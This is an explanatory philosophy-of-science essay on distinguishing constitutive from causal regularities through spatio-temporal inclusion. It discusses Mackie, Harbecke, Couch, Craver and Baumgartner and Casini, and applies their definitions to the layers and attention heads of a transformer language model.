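# Telling constitutive from causal regularities by inclusion in space and time

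## Why constitution and causation both appear as regularities

In the philosophy of science, constitution is the non-causal relation between a phenomenon, meaning the behaviour or capacity to be explained, and the activities of the parts that make it up, called its constituents. Causation links an event to further events that it brings about. Both relations can be observed as regularities, in which one kind of thing reliably accompanies another. Regularity theories of constitution start from such patterns, so they need a further condition to exclude causes. They require a constituent's activity to take place within the space and time that the phenomenon occupies.

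A house fire is the textbook causal case. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who trace such a fire to an electrical short-circuit. Fires regularly follow short-circuits near inflammable material, and the two are separate events. A constitutive case from neuroscience is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of the connection between two nerve cells after a burst of high-frequency stimulation. In the hippocampus, a brain region that rats need for learning their way around, potentiation regularly accompanies activity of NMDA receptors, channels that let calcium into the receiving cell once that cell is strongly excited. Harbecke (2014), in *Regularity Constitution and the Location of Mechanistic Levels*, treats the receptor activity as part of what potentiation consists in, not as an earlier event that causes it.

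The neuroscience example is less clear-cut than its popularity suggests. In Harbecke's summary of the biology, strong excitation expels the magnesium ions that block the channels, calcium flows in and activates certain enzymes, and the enzymes add receptors or make existing ones more sensitive, so the synapse stays more responsive for up to several hours. Someone who used "long-term potentiation" only for this lasting responsiveness would see that the receptor activity comes first and would probably call that activity a cause. Harbecke's classification works only if the term covers the whole process.

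### Explaining by causes and explaining by parts

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take the distinction between etiological and constitutive explanation from a 1984 book by the philosopher Wesley Salmon. An etiological explanation of an event cites causes in its past, while a constitutive explanation cites components within the event and how they work together. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. An etiological explanation of this behavior cites the worm's evolution and development. A constitutive explanation describes how sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, which intervening networks carry to the motor neurons and muscles that move the worm backwards. Campaner (2013), in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, expresses Salmon's distinction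 as the difference between asking how a phenomenon originated and asking why it works the way it does.

Salmon counted explanation by constituents and explanation by prior causes as two aspects of causal explanation, since the inner workings of a phenomenon are themselves causally connected. In the worm, the firing of a touch neuron helps cause the firing of a motor neuron. Both firings are constituents of the reversal, but the relation between each firing and the reversal as a whole is not causal.

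Something can be inside a whole without being one of its constituents. Couch points out in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance* that waste products float through the human eye without contributing to its capacity to discriminate colours, while the receptors in the retina are indispensable to it. A theory of constitution has to distinguish the two. Carl Craver's influential proposal in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) is to do this by experiment. A part counts as a component if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, traces much of the present interest in constitutive explanation to Craver's book. Harbecke objects that a drug which blocks NMDA receptors acts in the same region where the rat's learning takes place, so there may be no fact about whether it affects the learning only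 through the receptors. The regularity theory arose partly in answer to that difficulty, and it distinguishes relevant parts from irrelevant ones with a tool that Mackie developed for causes.

### Minimal sufficiency

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome occurs whenever the condition does, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Mackie's short-circuit was neither sufficient nor necessary for the house fire. It would not have started a fire with nothing inflammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot, and an overturned oil stove could have burned the house without it. But the short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler, along with whatever else the case required, were together sufficient. They also formed a minimally sufficient condition, because if any one of them had been missing, the rest would not have guaranteed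 a fire.

Other minimally sufficient conditions for the same fire, such as the one that includes the stove, stand beside this one as alternatives. Mackie joins them with "or". If the list of alternatives is complete, the outcome occurs exactly when at least one of them does. Write P for the outcome, A for the factor of interest, X for the companions A needs, and Y for all the alternatives that do without A. Then:

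P occurs if and only if (A and X) or Y.

When neither A nor X is sufficient alone, Mackie calls A an inus condition of P, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. "Necessary" here means only that A is not redundant within its own set. One advantage of the formula is that people can assert it without knowing everything in X and Y. For example, the experts can blame the short-circuit without listing every way a house might burn.

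Mackie relativises the formula to a background that he calls the causal field, in this case the house in something like its usual surroundings. He does so because hardly anything is sufficient without restriction. A nuclear explosion just after the short-circuit, for example, would have prevented the fire from taking its course. Minimality is also harder to define than it looks. Lewis, who preferred to analyse causation by asking what would have happened otherwise, notes in *Causation as Influence* (2004) that someone could mix relevant and irrelevant information into every item on a list. No item could then be removed without loss, yet the list would still contain irrelevant information. The minimality test therefore works only on factors that someone has already separated sensibly.

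Couch extends the idea from causes to parts. If a structure with parts A, B, C and D has some capacity, and on a given occasion that capacity requires A, B and C but not D, then A, B and C are relevant parts and D is not. He defines a relevant part as an insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient mechanism that realises the capacity. Couch argues that a person's first kidney is a relevant part even though the second could take over if it failed, because the first was needed for the filtering that actually took place on the occasion.

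Harbecke works with types of activity instead of single parts, and he keeps Mackie's "or", which allows for alternatives. One alternative, which he takes from work by Grover and Teyler, is a form of potentiation in the hippocampal area CA3 that does not involve NMDA receptors. NMDA receptor activity is thus one ingredient of one way potentiation can occur, just as the short-circuit is one ingredient of one way a house can burn.

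### The same pattern in both cases

The table gives both examples in Mackie's notation, followed by five combinations of presence and absence. The combinations are schematic, not measurements.

| | A | X | Y | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reading | short-circuit | inflammable material nearby, no sprinkler | overturned oil stove, with all it needs to start a fire | house fire |
| Constitutive reading | NMDA-receptor activity | the other processes needed at the synapse | a route without NMDA receptors | long-term potentiation |
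| Case 1 | present | present | absent | present |
| Case 2 | absent | present | absent | absent |
| Case 3 | present | absent | absent | absent |
| Case 4 | absent | absent | present | present |
| Case 5 | absent | absent | absent | absent |

Case 3 rules out A as a sufficient condition, and case 4 rules it out as a necessary one. The most important comparison is between cases 1 and 2, which differ only in A and in the outcome. By Mackie's reasoning, no sufficient condition for the outcome is complete in case 2, because the outcome is missing there. If the outcome has a necessary and sufficient condition among the factors under consideration, then some sufficient condition is complete in case 1, because the outcome is present there. A is the only factor that differs between the two cases, so it must belong to that sufficient condition.

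No step in this argument refers to time, place, or one thing producing another, so it applies to the receptors as well as to the short-circuit. Harbecke cites experiments by Richard Morris and his collaborators on rats learning to navigate a water maze, in which blocking the NMDA receptors of the hippocampus impaired spatial learning much as damage to the hippocampus did. These experiments compare case 1 with case 2, as does a fire investigator's test with and without a faulty wire. Adding more rows to the table would not distinguish constitution from causation, because a complete table for the formula is the same under both readings.

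Mackie recognized that the inus pattern is not enough even for causation. If A is an inus condition of P, then P is also an inus condition of A, provided that A has some necessary and sufficient condition of its own. This is because if P has occurred and none of the alternatives in Y has, then A must have occurred. For example, a fire in the absence of stoves and all other sources guarantees that there was a short-circuit, but the fire did not cause the short-circuit. Mackie therefore added a separate relation of causal priority, which he declined to equate with coming earlier in time. He called his account without this addition a regularity theory, because its causal laws are universal statements about what goes with what. Lewis makes a related point about a barometer. Its fall can be part of a minimally sufficient condition for a storm and precedes the storm, but low air pressure causes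 both.

The formula therefore fits a cause and its effect, the same pair in reverse, two effects of a common cause, and a constituent and its phenomenon. Distinguishing these relations requires a criterion other than the regularity.

### Distinctness, overlap and location

Philosophers of causation widely accept that an effect must be distinct from its cause. Lewis requires that the two be different events, that they not overlap, and that neither imply the other. In his examples, saying a whole sentence does not cause saying its first half, and saying it does not cause saying it loudly, although in each pair the one would not have happened without the other. Elsewhere he counts two events as distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and they have no part in common.

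Craver and colleagues apply this to mechanisms. An action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, has a rising phase that causes the later fall in voltage. But the whole action potential does not cause its rising phase, because it contains that phase, and the rising phase does not cause the whole, because it would then have to cause itself. Couch and Harbecke give similar reasons for calling constitution non-causal. Couch adds that a capacity is present at the same time as the mechanism that realises it, whereas an effect typically comes after its cause.

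A regularity theorist can use location to distinguish constitution from causation without assuming the distinction, because place and time can be checked without first settling what causes what. If the receptor activity occupies part of the potentiation's region, the two overlap, and by Lewis's restriction neither can cause the other. The regularity between them must have another source, most obviously constitution. If the short-circuit and the fire occupy separate regions, the restriction leaves causation open. The test needs both place and time, because a drug injected yesterday into the same patch of brain would pass a test of place alone, and a simultaneous event in another room would pass a test of time alone.

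However, Lewis's restriction concerns events that share parts, while a test of location concerns regions that overlap, and events in overlapping regions may not share parts. A radio can warm up while it plays a tune, in the same place and over the same minutes, but it is far from obvious that the warming is part of the playing. Harbecke removes this gap by stipulation. In his framework, the only individuals are regions of space-time, and activities are properties of those regions, so two instances that overlap share a part by definition. This lets his full definition combine minimal sufficiency with a requirement about where the instances lie. Anyone who thinks that two unrelated processes can fill one region will want minimal sufficiency to exclude the radio's warming.

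### The order of events in a forward pass

The regularity theorists wrote about nerve cells and eyes. Applying their condition to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, means working from their definitions, which requires only a little knowledge of the network's structure.

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The network first gives each token position a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total is the residual stream at that position. A typical layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward unit that works on each position separately. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can use information only from its own position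 and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into scores for the possible next tokens.

Write r₀ for the starting vector at a position and d₁ and d₂ for what the first and second layers add there. After two layers the residual stream is

r₂ = r₀ + d₁ + d₂.

The layers are not independent, although the sum makes them look like equal contributors. The second layer computes d₂ from the residual stream after the first layer has added to it, at this position and earlier ones, so a change in the first layer's output can change d₂. Within a single pass, the second layer's output cannot affect the first layer. Heads in the same layer all start from the same residual stream, and none uses another's output. A computational graph records these dependencies with arrows from each operation to those that use its result. An operation is upstream of every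 operation that can be reached by following the arrows from it.

Suppose the phenomenon is a model completing a repeated phrase, as when it predicts "heron" after "grey" in a passage where "grey heron" has already occurred. Suppose also that a head in the first layer is a nonredundant part of a minimally sufficient condition for this behaviour. If the phenomenon covers the whole forward pass, the head's activity falls inside it, so the head counts as a constituent. The same activity also causes some of what happens in the second layer. This need not be a contradiction, since the parts of one process can cause one another, as Lewis observes of a loudspeaker's feedback howl in his postscripts to "Causation". But if the phenomenon begins only at the second layer, the same head lies outside it and is a cause, not a constituent. The inclusion condition was meant to separate constituents from causes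 by their location. In a forward pass, it has to separate components that all run within one computation, where almost everything early affects what comes later.

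## What the inclusion condition says

Whether a first-layer head falls inside a phenomenon depends on what "inside" means. The most exact answer is a definition of constitution first given in Harbecke's *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010). After a referee found one clause ambiguous, Harbecke reworded it in his later paper on mechanistic levels and kept the new wording in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference* (2018).

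In the letters of Mackie's formula, A is the factor of interest, X its companions and P the phenomenon. A constitutes P if and only if:

- (i) A and X together form a minimally sufficient condition of P.
- (ii) This condition belongs to a list of alternatives, each minimally sufficient for P. P never occurs without at least one of them, and no alternative could come off the list without making that false.
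- (iii) If A and X occur together, then (a) their instances are part of an instance of P, and (b) that instance of P is part of the fusion of the instances of A and X.

An instance is a particular occurrence of a type of activity. A fusion is the whole made up of given parts and nothing else.

Clauses (i) and (ii) state the regularity that constitution shares with causation, and they make it deterministic. Harbecke thinks this fits scientific practice, because cognitive scientists expect a phenomenon whenever its full mechanism is in place and never expect it without some mechanism. He has to simplify his main example to fit the clauses, because the data were statistical. Domes and colleagues gave volunteers a nasal dose of either oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, or a placebo forty-five minutes before a brain scan. In Harbecke's yes-or-no version of the result, the relevant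 activation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, appears only in the oxytocin group. He concludes that oxytocin activity in the circuits linking cortex and amygdala partly constitutes the amygdala's activation.

The nasal dose is plainly a cause, but the same comparison would give the same result for it, because one group received it and the other did not. It is not a constituent because it entered the nose, 45 minutes beforehand, and only clause (iii) makes that place and time relevant.

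Clause (iii) applies only when A and X occur together. If NMDA receptors open at a synapse where the other requirements for potentiation are missing, no potentiation occurs that could contain the receptor activity. When A and X do occur together, the mechanism cannot extend beyond the phenomenon under part (a), and the phenomenon cannot extend beyond the mechanism under part (b). Harbecke defends part (b) by saying it would be strange if a rat's neural mechanisms made up a learning process that took place partly outside the rat. If the process does extend outside the rat, the mechanism must also include something there.

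His prose summaries of clause (iii) do not quite agree. In the paper on levels, he says the mechanism must take up at least as much space and time as the phenomenon. In 2018 he says the phenomenon must take up at least as much as its complete mechanism, and must occur "at least partially" where the mechanism does. A reader of only the 2018 summary could think that a phenomenon may extend beyond its mechanism. The formal clause, which is the same in both papers, rules this out. The rest of his theory depends on the formal version.

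### Regions as the only individuals

People usually describe a mechanism by naming entities, such as a receptor, and activities, such as its opening. Harbecke replaces both with regions of space-time. Where a neuroscientist would say that a receptor is active, he says that a region has the property of hosting an active receptor. A type of activity is then the set of regions that have the corresponding property.

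Harbecke admits that treating regions as individuals is an unusual way to talk. He argues that scientists care more about kinds of events than about particular ones, and that the difference between entities and activities is unimportant. Treating regions this way also lets him define constitution without phrases such as "underlies" and "is responsible for", which the theory is meant to explain and so cannot use. He can define it by which regions have which properties and which regions are parts of which, leaving only parthood in space and time undefined.

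Parthood between regions also avoids an ambiguity in the word "part". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) distinguishes a broad sense, in which any portion of a thing is a part, however arbitrary, from a narrower sense that covers only functional components. One region is part of another in the broad sense, so clause (iii) doesn't depend on what a part does. Clauses (i) and (ii) cover what it contributes.

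In its ordinary sense, though, "hosting" is too broad. If a patch of membrane hosts an active receptor, so do the synapse, the hippocampus and the rat. If all these regions counted as instances of receptor activity, anyone could satisfy clause (iii) by choosing a region exactly as large as the phenomenon. The clause has content only if an instance is the smallest region in which the activity occurs. The receptor's instance is then a tiny patch of membrane over a short time, and the companions have to account for the rest of the phenomenon's region.

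### Why the mechanism and the phenomenon fill the same region

Harbecke assumes General Extensional Mereology, a theory of parts and wholes. It starts from three principles that most such theories share: everything is part of itself, a part of a part is a part of the whole, and no two things are part of each other. It adds two stronger principles. The first is that if one thing is not part of another, it has some part that does not overlap the other. The second is that any collection of things has a fusion, which overlaps exactly those things that overlap at least one member of the collection.

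These principles turn clause (iii) into an equality. Let a be the region of A's instance, x the region of its companions, and p the region of the phenomenon.

1. The regions a and x have a fusion, m, because any things do. This is the region of the complete mechanism.
2. By part (a) of the clause, a and x are each part of p. It follows that m is part of p. If it were not, m would have some part that does not overlap p. But every part of m overlaps a or x, and both of those lie within p.
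3. By part (b), p is part of m.
4. No two things are part of each other, so p and m are the same region.

The complete mechanism and the phenomenon therefore have the same boundaries in space and begin and end together. A single constituent may take up much less space and time. If a phenomenon lasts an hour and one constituent is active for a minute, the other constituents have to cover the remaining fifty-nine minutes. This requirement is in tension with minimality.

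Philosophers have disputed both of the main principles in this argument. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a statue and its clay are part of each other and yet distinct, which would block step 4. Others object to unrestricted fusion because it implies that the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey make up a further object, and a ban on such fusions could block step 1. Neither objection has much force against regions. A scattered region is no stranger than a country with islands, and it is hard to see how two regions could coincide exactly and still be two. If mechanisms and phenomena were objects or events, someone could accept that they share all their boundaries and still insist, as Thomson does about the statue and its clay, that they are two things. Harbecke prevents this reply by choosing regions as his individuals.

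### A test for identity

The argument shows that, on a particular occasion, one region is both a complete mechanism and a phenomenon. It does not yet show that the two types are the same, because types are sets of regions, and two sets can share one member but differ in others.

Harbecke uses the list in clause (ii) to decide whether P is identical to its mechanism or on a higher level. Suppose research shows that the list has only one entry, the condition made up of A and X. Then P occurs if and only if A and X occur together, and they always fill the same region, so P and the conjunction of A and X have all their instances in common. If this holds by law and not by coincidence, Harbecke concludes that the two are identical. If the list has a second entry, P has instances that the conjunction of A and X lacks, so the two types differ, and Harbecke places P on a higher level than the members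 of either condition.

Two types may share all their instances as a matter of law and still not be identical. David Lewis required identical types to coincide in every possible world, including worlds with other laws. Harbecke sides with D. H. Mellor, who argued that scientists can establish only what holds in this world and in worlds sufficiently like it, so Lewis's standard would put discoveries such as the identity of water with H₂O out of reach. This reply is weaker than it looks because it concerns what scientists can find out. A defender of Lewis's standard can accept lawful coincidence as good evidence of identity without taking it to be identity.

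Other theorists reject the test's positive verdict in advance. In *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, Baumgartner and Casini assume that phenomena are never identical to their constituents, which they describe as a standard commitment in the literature on mechanisms. Molina Marchese (2026) argues that mechanists in general are not entitled to this assumption, because their other commitments imply type identities and so reduce mental states to brain states.

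### Spatial memory in rats

Harbecke's worked example has four types of activity:

- F: NMDA receptors become active at the synapses of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the hippocampus, in an area called CA1.
- G: pyramidal cells in the hippocampus undergo long-term potentiation.
- H: the hippocampus generates a spatial map.
- I: the rat develops spatial memory.

He summarises the research as three claims, in which the arrow stands for the whole definition, including clause (iii):

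(F and X₁) or Y₁ ⇒ G

(G and X₂) or Y₂ ⇒ H

(H and X₃) or Y₃ ⇒ I

Each X stands for companions and each Y for alternative routes, most of them unknown. Harbecke thinks this vagueness accurately reflects the state of a theory during ongoing research. Further experiments might identify two more constituents of G, perhaps activities of other receptors at the same synapses. These would then be named separately instead of being included in X₁. If F and these two constituents were sufficient on their own, X₁ would be empty and the first mechanism would be complete.

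The same-region result constrains what the companions can be. When each phenomenon comes about by its first route, G fills the region of F and X₁, H fills the region of G and X₂, and I fills the region of H and X₃. So the development of the memory fills the combined regions of F, X₁, X₂ and X₃. Receptor activation is brief, but potentiation lasts up to several hours, so X₁ has to include whatever happens at the synapse during those hours, such as the activity of the added receptors. A spatial map involves many synapses, so X₂ has to cover the others.

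The extent of X₃ depends on what "developing spatial memory" includes. If it includes swimming the maze, the phenomenon's region takes in the rat's whole body and perhaps some of the water. If it includes only storing information, the region may stay within the brain. The experiments do not settle this. Sullivan (2010), in *Reconsidering 'spatial memory' and the Morris water maze*, finds that researchers who used the maze described the phenomenon it isolates in many different ways, including as "spatial learning" and "spatial navigation".

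Inclusion holds down the whole chain because a part of a part is a part, but constitution may not, so each link needs its own test. Harbecke notes that minimal sufficiency is not transitive, although sufficiency is. Suppose the companions in X₂ already guaranteed that the NMDA receptors were active. Replacing G in the second claim with F and X₁ would then make F redundant. F would not be a constituent of the map by this route, even though it constitutes the potentiation and lies inside the map's region.

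The exception in area CA3 concerns Y₁. Since potentiation there can occur without NMDA receptors, G has at least two sufficient conditions. Harbecke infers that potentiation is not identical to the NMDA mechanism and belongs to a higher level. Clause (iii) still holds for both mechanisms, because it compares each one with its own instance of the phenomenon. An episode of potentiation in CA3 fills the region of its own mechanism there, regardless of the receptors in CA1.

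But the inference depends on how widely G applies. Harbecke first describes the phenomenon as potentiation at the synapses of CA1 pyramidal cells. When he assigns the letters, however, G is the potentiation of pyramidal cells in the hippocampus. Potentiation in CA3 is a second route to this wider phenomenon, but it is not an instance of the narrower one, so it cannot show that the narrower one has two routes. If CA1 had no other route of its own, the test would imply that potentiation in CA1 is identical to the NMDA mechanism. This is the opposite of the result for the wider phenomenon, even though the biological facts are the same.

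### Other ways to require parthood

Couch's account, which also builds on Mackie, has no clause like (iii). Couch instead distinguishes constitution from causation by holding that a capacity and its mechanism are simultaneous, and that the mechanism makes the capacity's presence metaphysically certain, which is a stronger tie than the one between a cause and its effect.

Requiring simultaneity is weaker than requiring inclusion in a region, because it does not exclude something that happens nearby at the same moment. Couch therefore relies on the idea that a relevant part belongs to the structure that has the capacity. Simultaneity also needs a careful definition when a process has stages. In Couch's example of the eye, light passes through the pupil, changes molecules in the receptors and leads to a signal in the optic nerve. No single stage need last as long as the eye's whole act of telling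 two colours apart. "At the same time" therefore has to mean that the whole sequence and the whole act share an interval, as Harbecke's clause implies.

The two accounts also differ on symmetry. Couch accepts that his relation of relevance is symmetrical, as Mackie's inus relation is, so if a receptor is relevant to a capacity, the capacity is relevant to the receptor. Harbecke's clause allows this only in special cases. A receptor's activity, for example, lies within the potentiation but does not contain it.

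The stronger necessity matters when only a law of nature connects two things. Some philosophers think that brain processes give rise to conscious experiences by laws that could have been different. If such an experience occurred exactly where and when the brain process did, it could satisfy all of Harbecke's clauses. But it would fail Couch's requirement, because the brain process would not guarantee the experience under different laws. Couch's standard is arguably closer to what people mean by one thing making up another. It is also much harder to apply than a condition on location, which people can look up, because experiments reveal only what the actual laws allow.

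Craver's 2007 account combines mutual manipulability, an experimental test, with the requirement that the component X is part of the system S that shows the behaviour. This requirement concerns where objects are and does not constrain when their activities occur. When Baumgartner and Casini restate Craver's theory, they extend the requirement so that X must be part of S in space and time, and X's activity must be part of S's activity. Their own theory keeps a thin notion of parthood, which they spell out in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. One thing is part of another if the region it occupies lies within the region the other occupies. They require every instance of the set of constituents to be contained in some instance of the phenomenon. They cite Ground Mereology, which has only the three shared principles and does not guarantee that fusions exist. Their theory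 has no counterpart to part (b) of Harbecke's clause.

The table shows whether four cases meet each requirement. It covers only what each account adds to its regularity or experimental test, so a case may meet a requirement without being a case of constitution.

| Case | Harbecke | Couch | Craver (2007) | Baumgartner and Casini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receptor in the rat was active a week before the learning began | fails | fails | passes, because the receptor is part of the rat | fails |
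| An electrode in the hippocampus warms slightly during the learning | passes part (a) | depends on whether the electrode belongs to the structure | fails, if the electrode is not part of the rat | passes |
| The constituents together leave some of the phenomenon's region empty | fails part (b) | passes | passes | passes |
| Only a law of nature connects a process with something in exactly the same region | passes | fails | passes | passes |

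Craver later gave up the requirement. Baumgartner and Casini report that Craver, Glennan and Povich came to think the earlier diagrams of mechanisms had confused the inclusion of objects in space with the inclusion of activities in time. They redescribed a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output, and its constituents as whatever lies causally between them. They considered it an advantage that constituents no longer had to be spatio-temporal parts.

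A bicycle illustrates the problem with this. Craver and colleagues take pedalling as the input and movement as the output, and they count the bottom bracket, which holds the axle of the cranks in the frame, as a constituent. Pedalling has no effect on the bracket, which only has to be there. Baumgartner and Casini object that the same is true of gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road, so a theory that counts the bracket as a constituent for this reason must count them too. The obvious way to keep the bracket and exclude gravity is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle.

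This is a good argument for some parthood requirement, but it better supports Craver's original requirement, which is about objects. Gravity acts throughout the region that the moving bicycle occupies, so a requirement that one region contain another does not exclude it. Harbecke's regularity clauses may not exclude it either, because without gravity the wheels would not grip the road. He would have to treat gravity as background, much as Mackie treats the usual surroundings of a house.

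### Inside without being a constituent

Baumgartner and Casini use a car to show that containment is not enough for constitution. While the car cruises, its running engine, transmission and turning wheels are constituents of its movement. The ashtray and the air conditioning are also inside the car for the whole journey, but they contribute nothing to the movement. The air conditioning is the more instructive example because the engine drives it. It starts and stops with the engine, so its activity closely tracks the car's movement, even though it is only a side effect of one of the constituents.

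Harbecke constructs an abstract case of the same kind, in which two causal chains run through the region of a phenomenon. In the first, two factors jointly cause a third, which causes a fourth, and the phenomenon depends on all of them. In the second, one factor causes another, and neither has any bearing on the phenomenon. Every factor in both chains meets the inclusion condition. An experimenter who varies the factors while holding other conditions constant will find that changes in the first chain alter the phenomenon and changes in the second do not. Minimal sufficiency therefore excludes the second chain without any appeal to location.

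Alexander Gebharter's proposal uses regularity and location in separate steps. As Casini and Baumgartner describe it in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, a standard algorithm for discovering causes first searches data on phenomena and their parts together, as if constitution were a kind of direct causation. One then uses knowledge of which instances overlap to sort the dependencies it finds into constitutive and causal ones.

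Casini and Baumgartner think the search goes wrong before the sorting begins. Their example is an amplifier with two transistors in series. Ignoring noise, if the input is 2 volts, the first transistor doubles it, adding 2 volts, and the second quadruples the result, adding 12. The total gain is the sum, 14 volts. Because the two gains determine the total, once they are known the total provides no further information about the input or about distortion in the loudspeaker. The algorithm assumes that variables without such a statistical connection have no direct causal connection, so it treats the total gain as having no causes or effects. Knowing where things are located cannot restore the causal links that the search missed.

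Baumgartner and Casini do not object to using location. They call parthood necessary but not sufficient for constitution, and they note that proposals for discovering constituents, including Harbecke's and Couch's, usually assume that we already know which parts lie where. Kistler (2025) similarly uses spatio-temporal constraints to merge separate models into one that contains both causal and constitutive relations. But containment excludes causes only if we also assume that causes never overlap their effects. Baumgartner and Casini observe that few theories of causation state this assumption explicitly, and that Bert Leuridan allows some causal relations between things that overlap.

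## Drawing the boundaries of the phenomenon

To apply the inclusion condition, researchers compare the region of space and time in which a part is active with the region the phenomenon occupies. They can often measure the part's region, for example by recording which receptors open and when. The phenomenon's region depends on what they take the phenomenon to be, and on some common views it has none.

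### Objects doing things

In *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, Kaiser and Krickel (2016) examine four answers from the literature on mechanisms and defend a fifth. One of their examples is muscle contraction, in which a nerve signal reaches a muscle fibre, protein filaments inside the fibre slide past each other, and the fibre shortens.

If the phenomenon is the end state, the shortened fibre, then it starts only when the sliding is over, so the sliding falls outside it and counts as a cause. If the phenomenon is the fibre's capacity to contract, it is present even while the fibre rests. Kaiser and Krickel object that a mechanism is something that actually happens, so it can constitute an exercise of the capacity but not the capacity itself. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser raises this objection against regularity theories, such as Couch's, that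 take phenomena to be capacities.

Contracting considered apart from any fibre has a duration but no location, because only the thing that contracts has spatial parts, so the sliding cannot be spatially inside it. If the phenomenon is instead the arriving signal plus the shortened fibre, the sliding is again outside, because it happens between the two.

Kaiser and Krickel take a phenomenon to be an object engaged in some process, event or state, such as a muscle fibre contracting. The object determines where the phenomenon is, and the process determines when it starts and ends. The sliding of the filaments is therefore included in both space and time, because it happens inside the fibre while the fibre contracts.

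This answer gives a definite region, but that region doesn't always contain the whole mechanism. For example, ions outside a neuron's membrane take part when it fires. Kaiser and Krickel therefore require every component to act during the phenomenon, but only most components to lie within the object. They disagree with each other about whether the remaining components must be inside the object at some time while the mechanism runs.

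Harbecke's clause requires all of a phenomenon's constituents to lie within its region. If that region is the neuron while it fires, an ion that stays outside is not a constituent. Harbecke would have to accept this or extend the region to include some of the surrounding fluid. His remark about learning that extends outside the rat leaves a similar choice open. It requires the learning and its mechanism to have the same boundary, but that boundary could be the rat's skin or the wall of the maze.

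### Phenomena without an edge

Some phenomena involve no object whose surface could serve as a boundary. Craver and colleagues mention erosion on a riverbank and Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules deflect blue light more strongly than red, making the sky blue. A geologist can choose a stretch of bank and a period, say from one spring flood to the next, but nothing in the river marks the limits of either.

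Cases like these are one reason Craver and colleagues redescribed a phenomenon as a process from an input to an output, such as from the touch on the roundworm's head to its backward movement. Such a process occupies the region where its stages occur. But finding that region requires knowing which events are stages, and the inclusion condition was supposed to help decide this. Craver and colleagues make a related point when they drop their own parthood requirement. If the system is just the collection of relevant parts, they say, requiring that the parts belong to it is uninformative.

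The input and output at least limit the process in time, though not exactly. Craver and colleagues describe the process as beginning with its input and ending with its output, but also place both outside it. The touch is therefore part of the worm's reversal on the first description and a cause of it on the second.

Baumgartner and Casini take the proposal to identify the phenomenon with merely a relation that pairs input values with output values. Tapping the worm changes the input but not this relation. Changing the relation would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Such a relation has no particular location, so nothing can lie inside it. They conclude that constitutive explanation, so understood, is just a kind of causal explanation. Their reading is a little harsh, since Craver and colleagues call the phenomenon a process. But it fits the experiments that Craver and colleagues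 describe, which measure only the input, the output and the component.

To apply the inclusion condition, then, one must be able to state the phenomenon's extent in space and time without first listing its parts. One can do this by specifying an object and a period, or a process with stipulated limits.

### From one attention head to a whole answer

The conclusions below about a language model are again inferences from the philosophers' definitions. Suppose a user asks a model which birds nest on a certain lake. The model sends a query to a search engine, reads the result and writes that the grey heron nests there. Two sentences later, it writes "grey" again and then predicts "heron".

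A researcher could pick out at least five phenomena in this episode, from the behaviour of one attention head to the model and the search engine together answering the question. In each, something does something over a period, so each has a region of the kind Kaiser and Krickel describe. The bare relation between a repeated "grey" and the prediction "heron" has no such region, so it is not in the table.

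The table tracks three earlier activities across the five phenomena, on the assumption that each activity makes a difference to the prediction and is nonredundant for any phenomenon that contains it.

| Phenomenon | A first-layer head's activity in the pass that predicts the second "heron" | The earlier pass that processed the first "heron" | The search engine's lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second-layer head attends to the first "heron" | cause | cause | cause |
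| The second layer does all its work in that pass | cause | cause | cause |
| The model runs the whole pass | constituent | cause | cause |
| The model writes the whole answer | constituent | constituent | cause |
| The model and the search engine answer the question | constituent | constituent | constituent |

Nothing about the activities themselves changes from row to row. Only the phenomenon to which the table relates them does.

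The second row adds the other heads of the second layer. These heads were outside the first phenomenon but did not cause it, because heads in the same layer do not use each other's outputs. So something can be outside a phenomenon without being a cause of it.

The second column depends on whether the model generated the text or received it in the prompt. When a model generates text, it normally processes only the newest token in each pass and reads stored results for the earlier ones. The work it did on the first "heron" therefore belongs to an earlier pass. If a user had pasted the same text into the prompt, a single pass would normally have processed all of it, including the first "heron". The description "the pass that predicts the second 'heron'" fits both cases, but the boundary is different in each.

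The search engine is a borderline case in the fourth row. It does its lookup while the model is producing the answer, but on another machine. By Harbecke's standard, it is outside. Kaiser and Krickel could include it even here, as they include the ions outside the neuron, if most of the components are inside the model.

### Turning causes into constituents

The table suggests an objection. If a wider boundary turns the search engine from a cause into a constituent, it seems that anyone could turn any cause into a constituent by choosing a wide enough phenomenon. The distinction between causes and constituents would then reflect only how we choose to describe the phenomenon.

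Philosophers of mind have faced a version of this problem in the debate over extended cognition, the view that some mental processes include things outside the brain. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, proposed that Craver's experimental test, mutual manipulability, could be used to find the boundary. Cognition would extend as far as the parts that pass the test. Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, reply that the test applies only to parts of the phenomenon, and that the definition of the phenomenon has to set the boundaries first.

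Their main example is an experiment by Ballard and colleagues, in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen. A person who memorised each block's colour and position together would need to look at the pattern only once per block, but for most blocks people looked again. When they had to keep looking at the centre of the screen, they took longer and made more mistakes. Eye movements clearly affect the copying, but the experiment does not show where the boundary of the thinking lies, and so whether eye movements are part of it.

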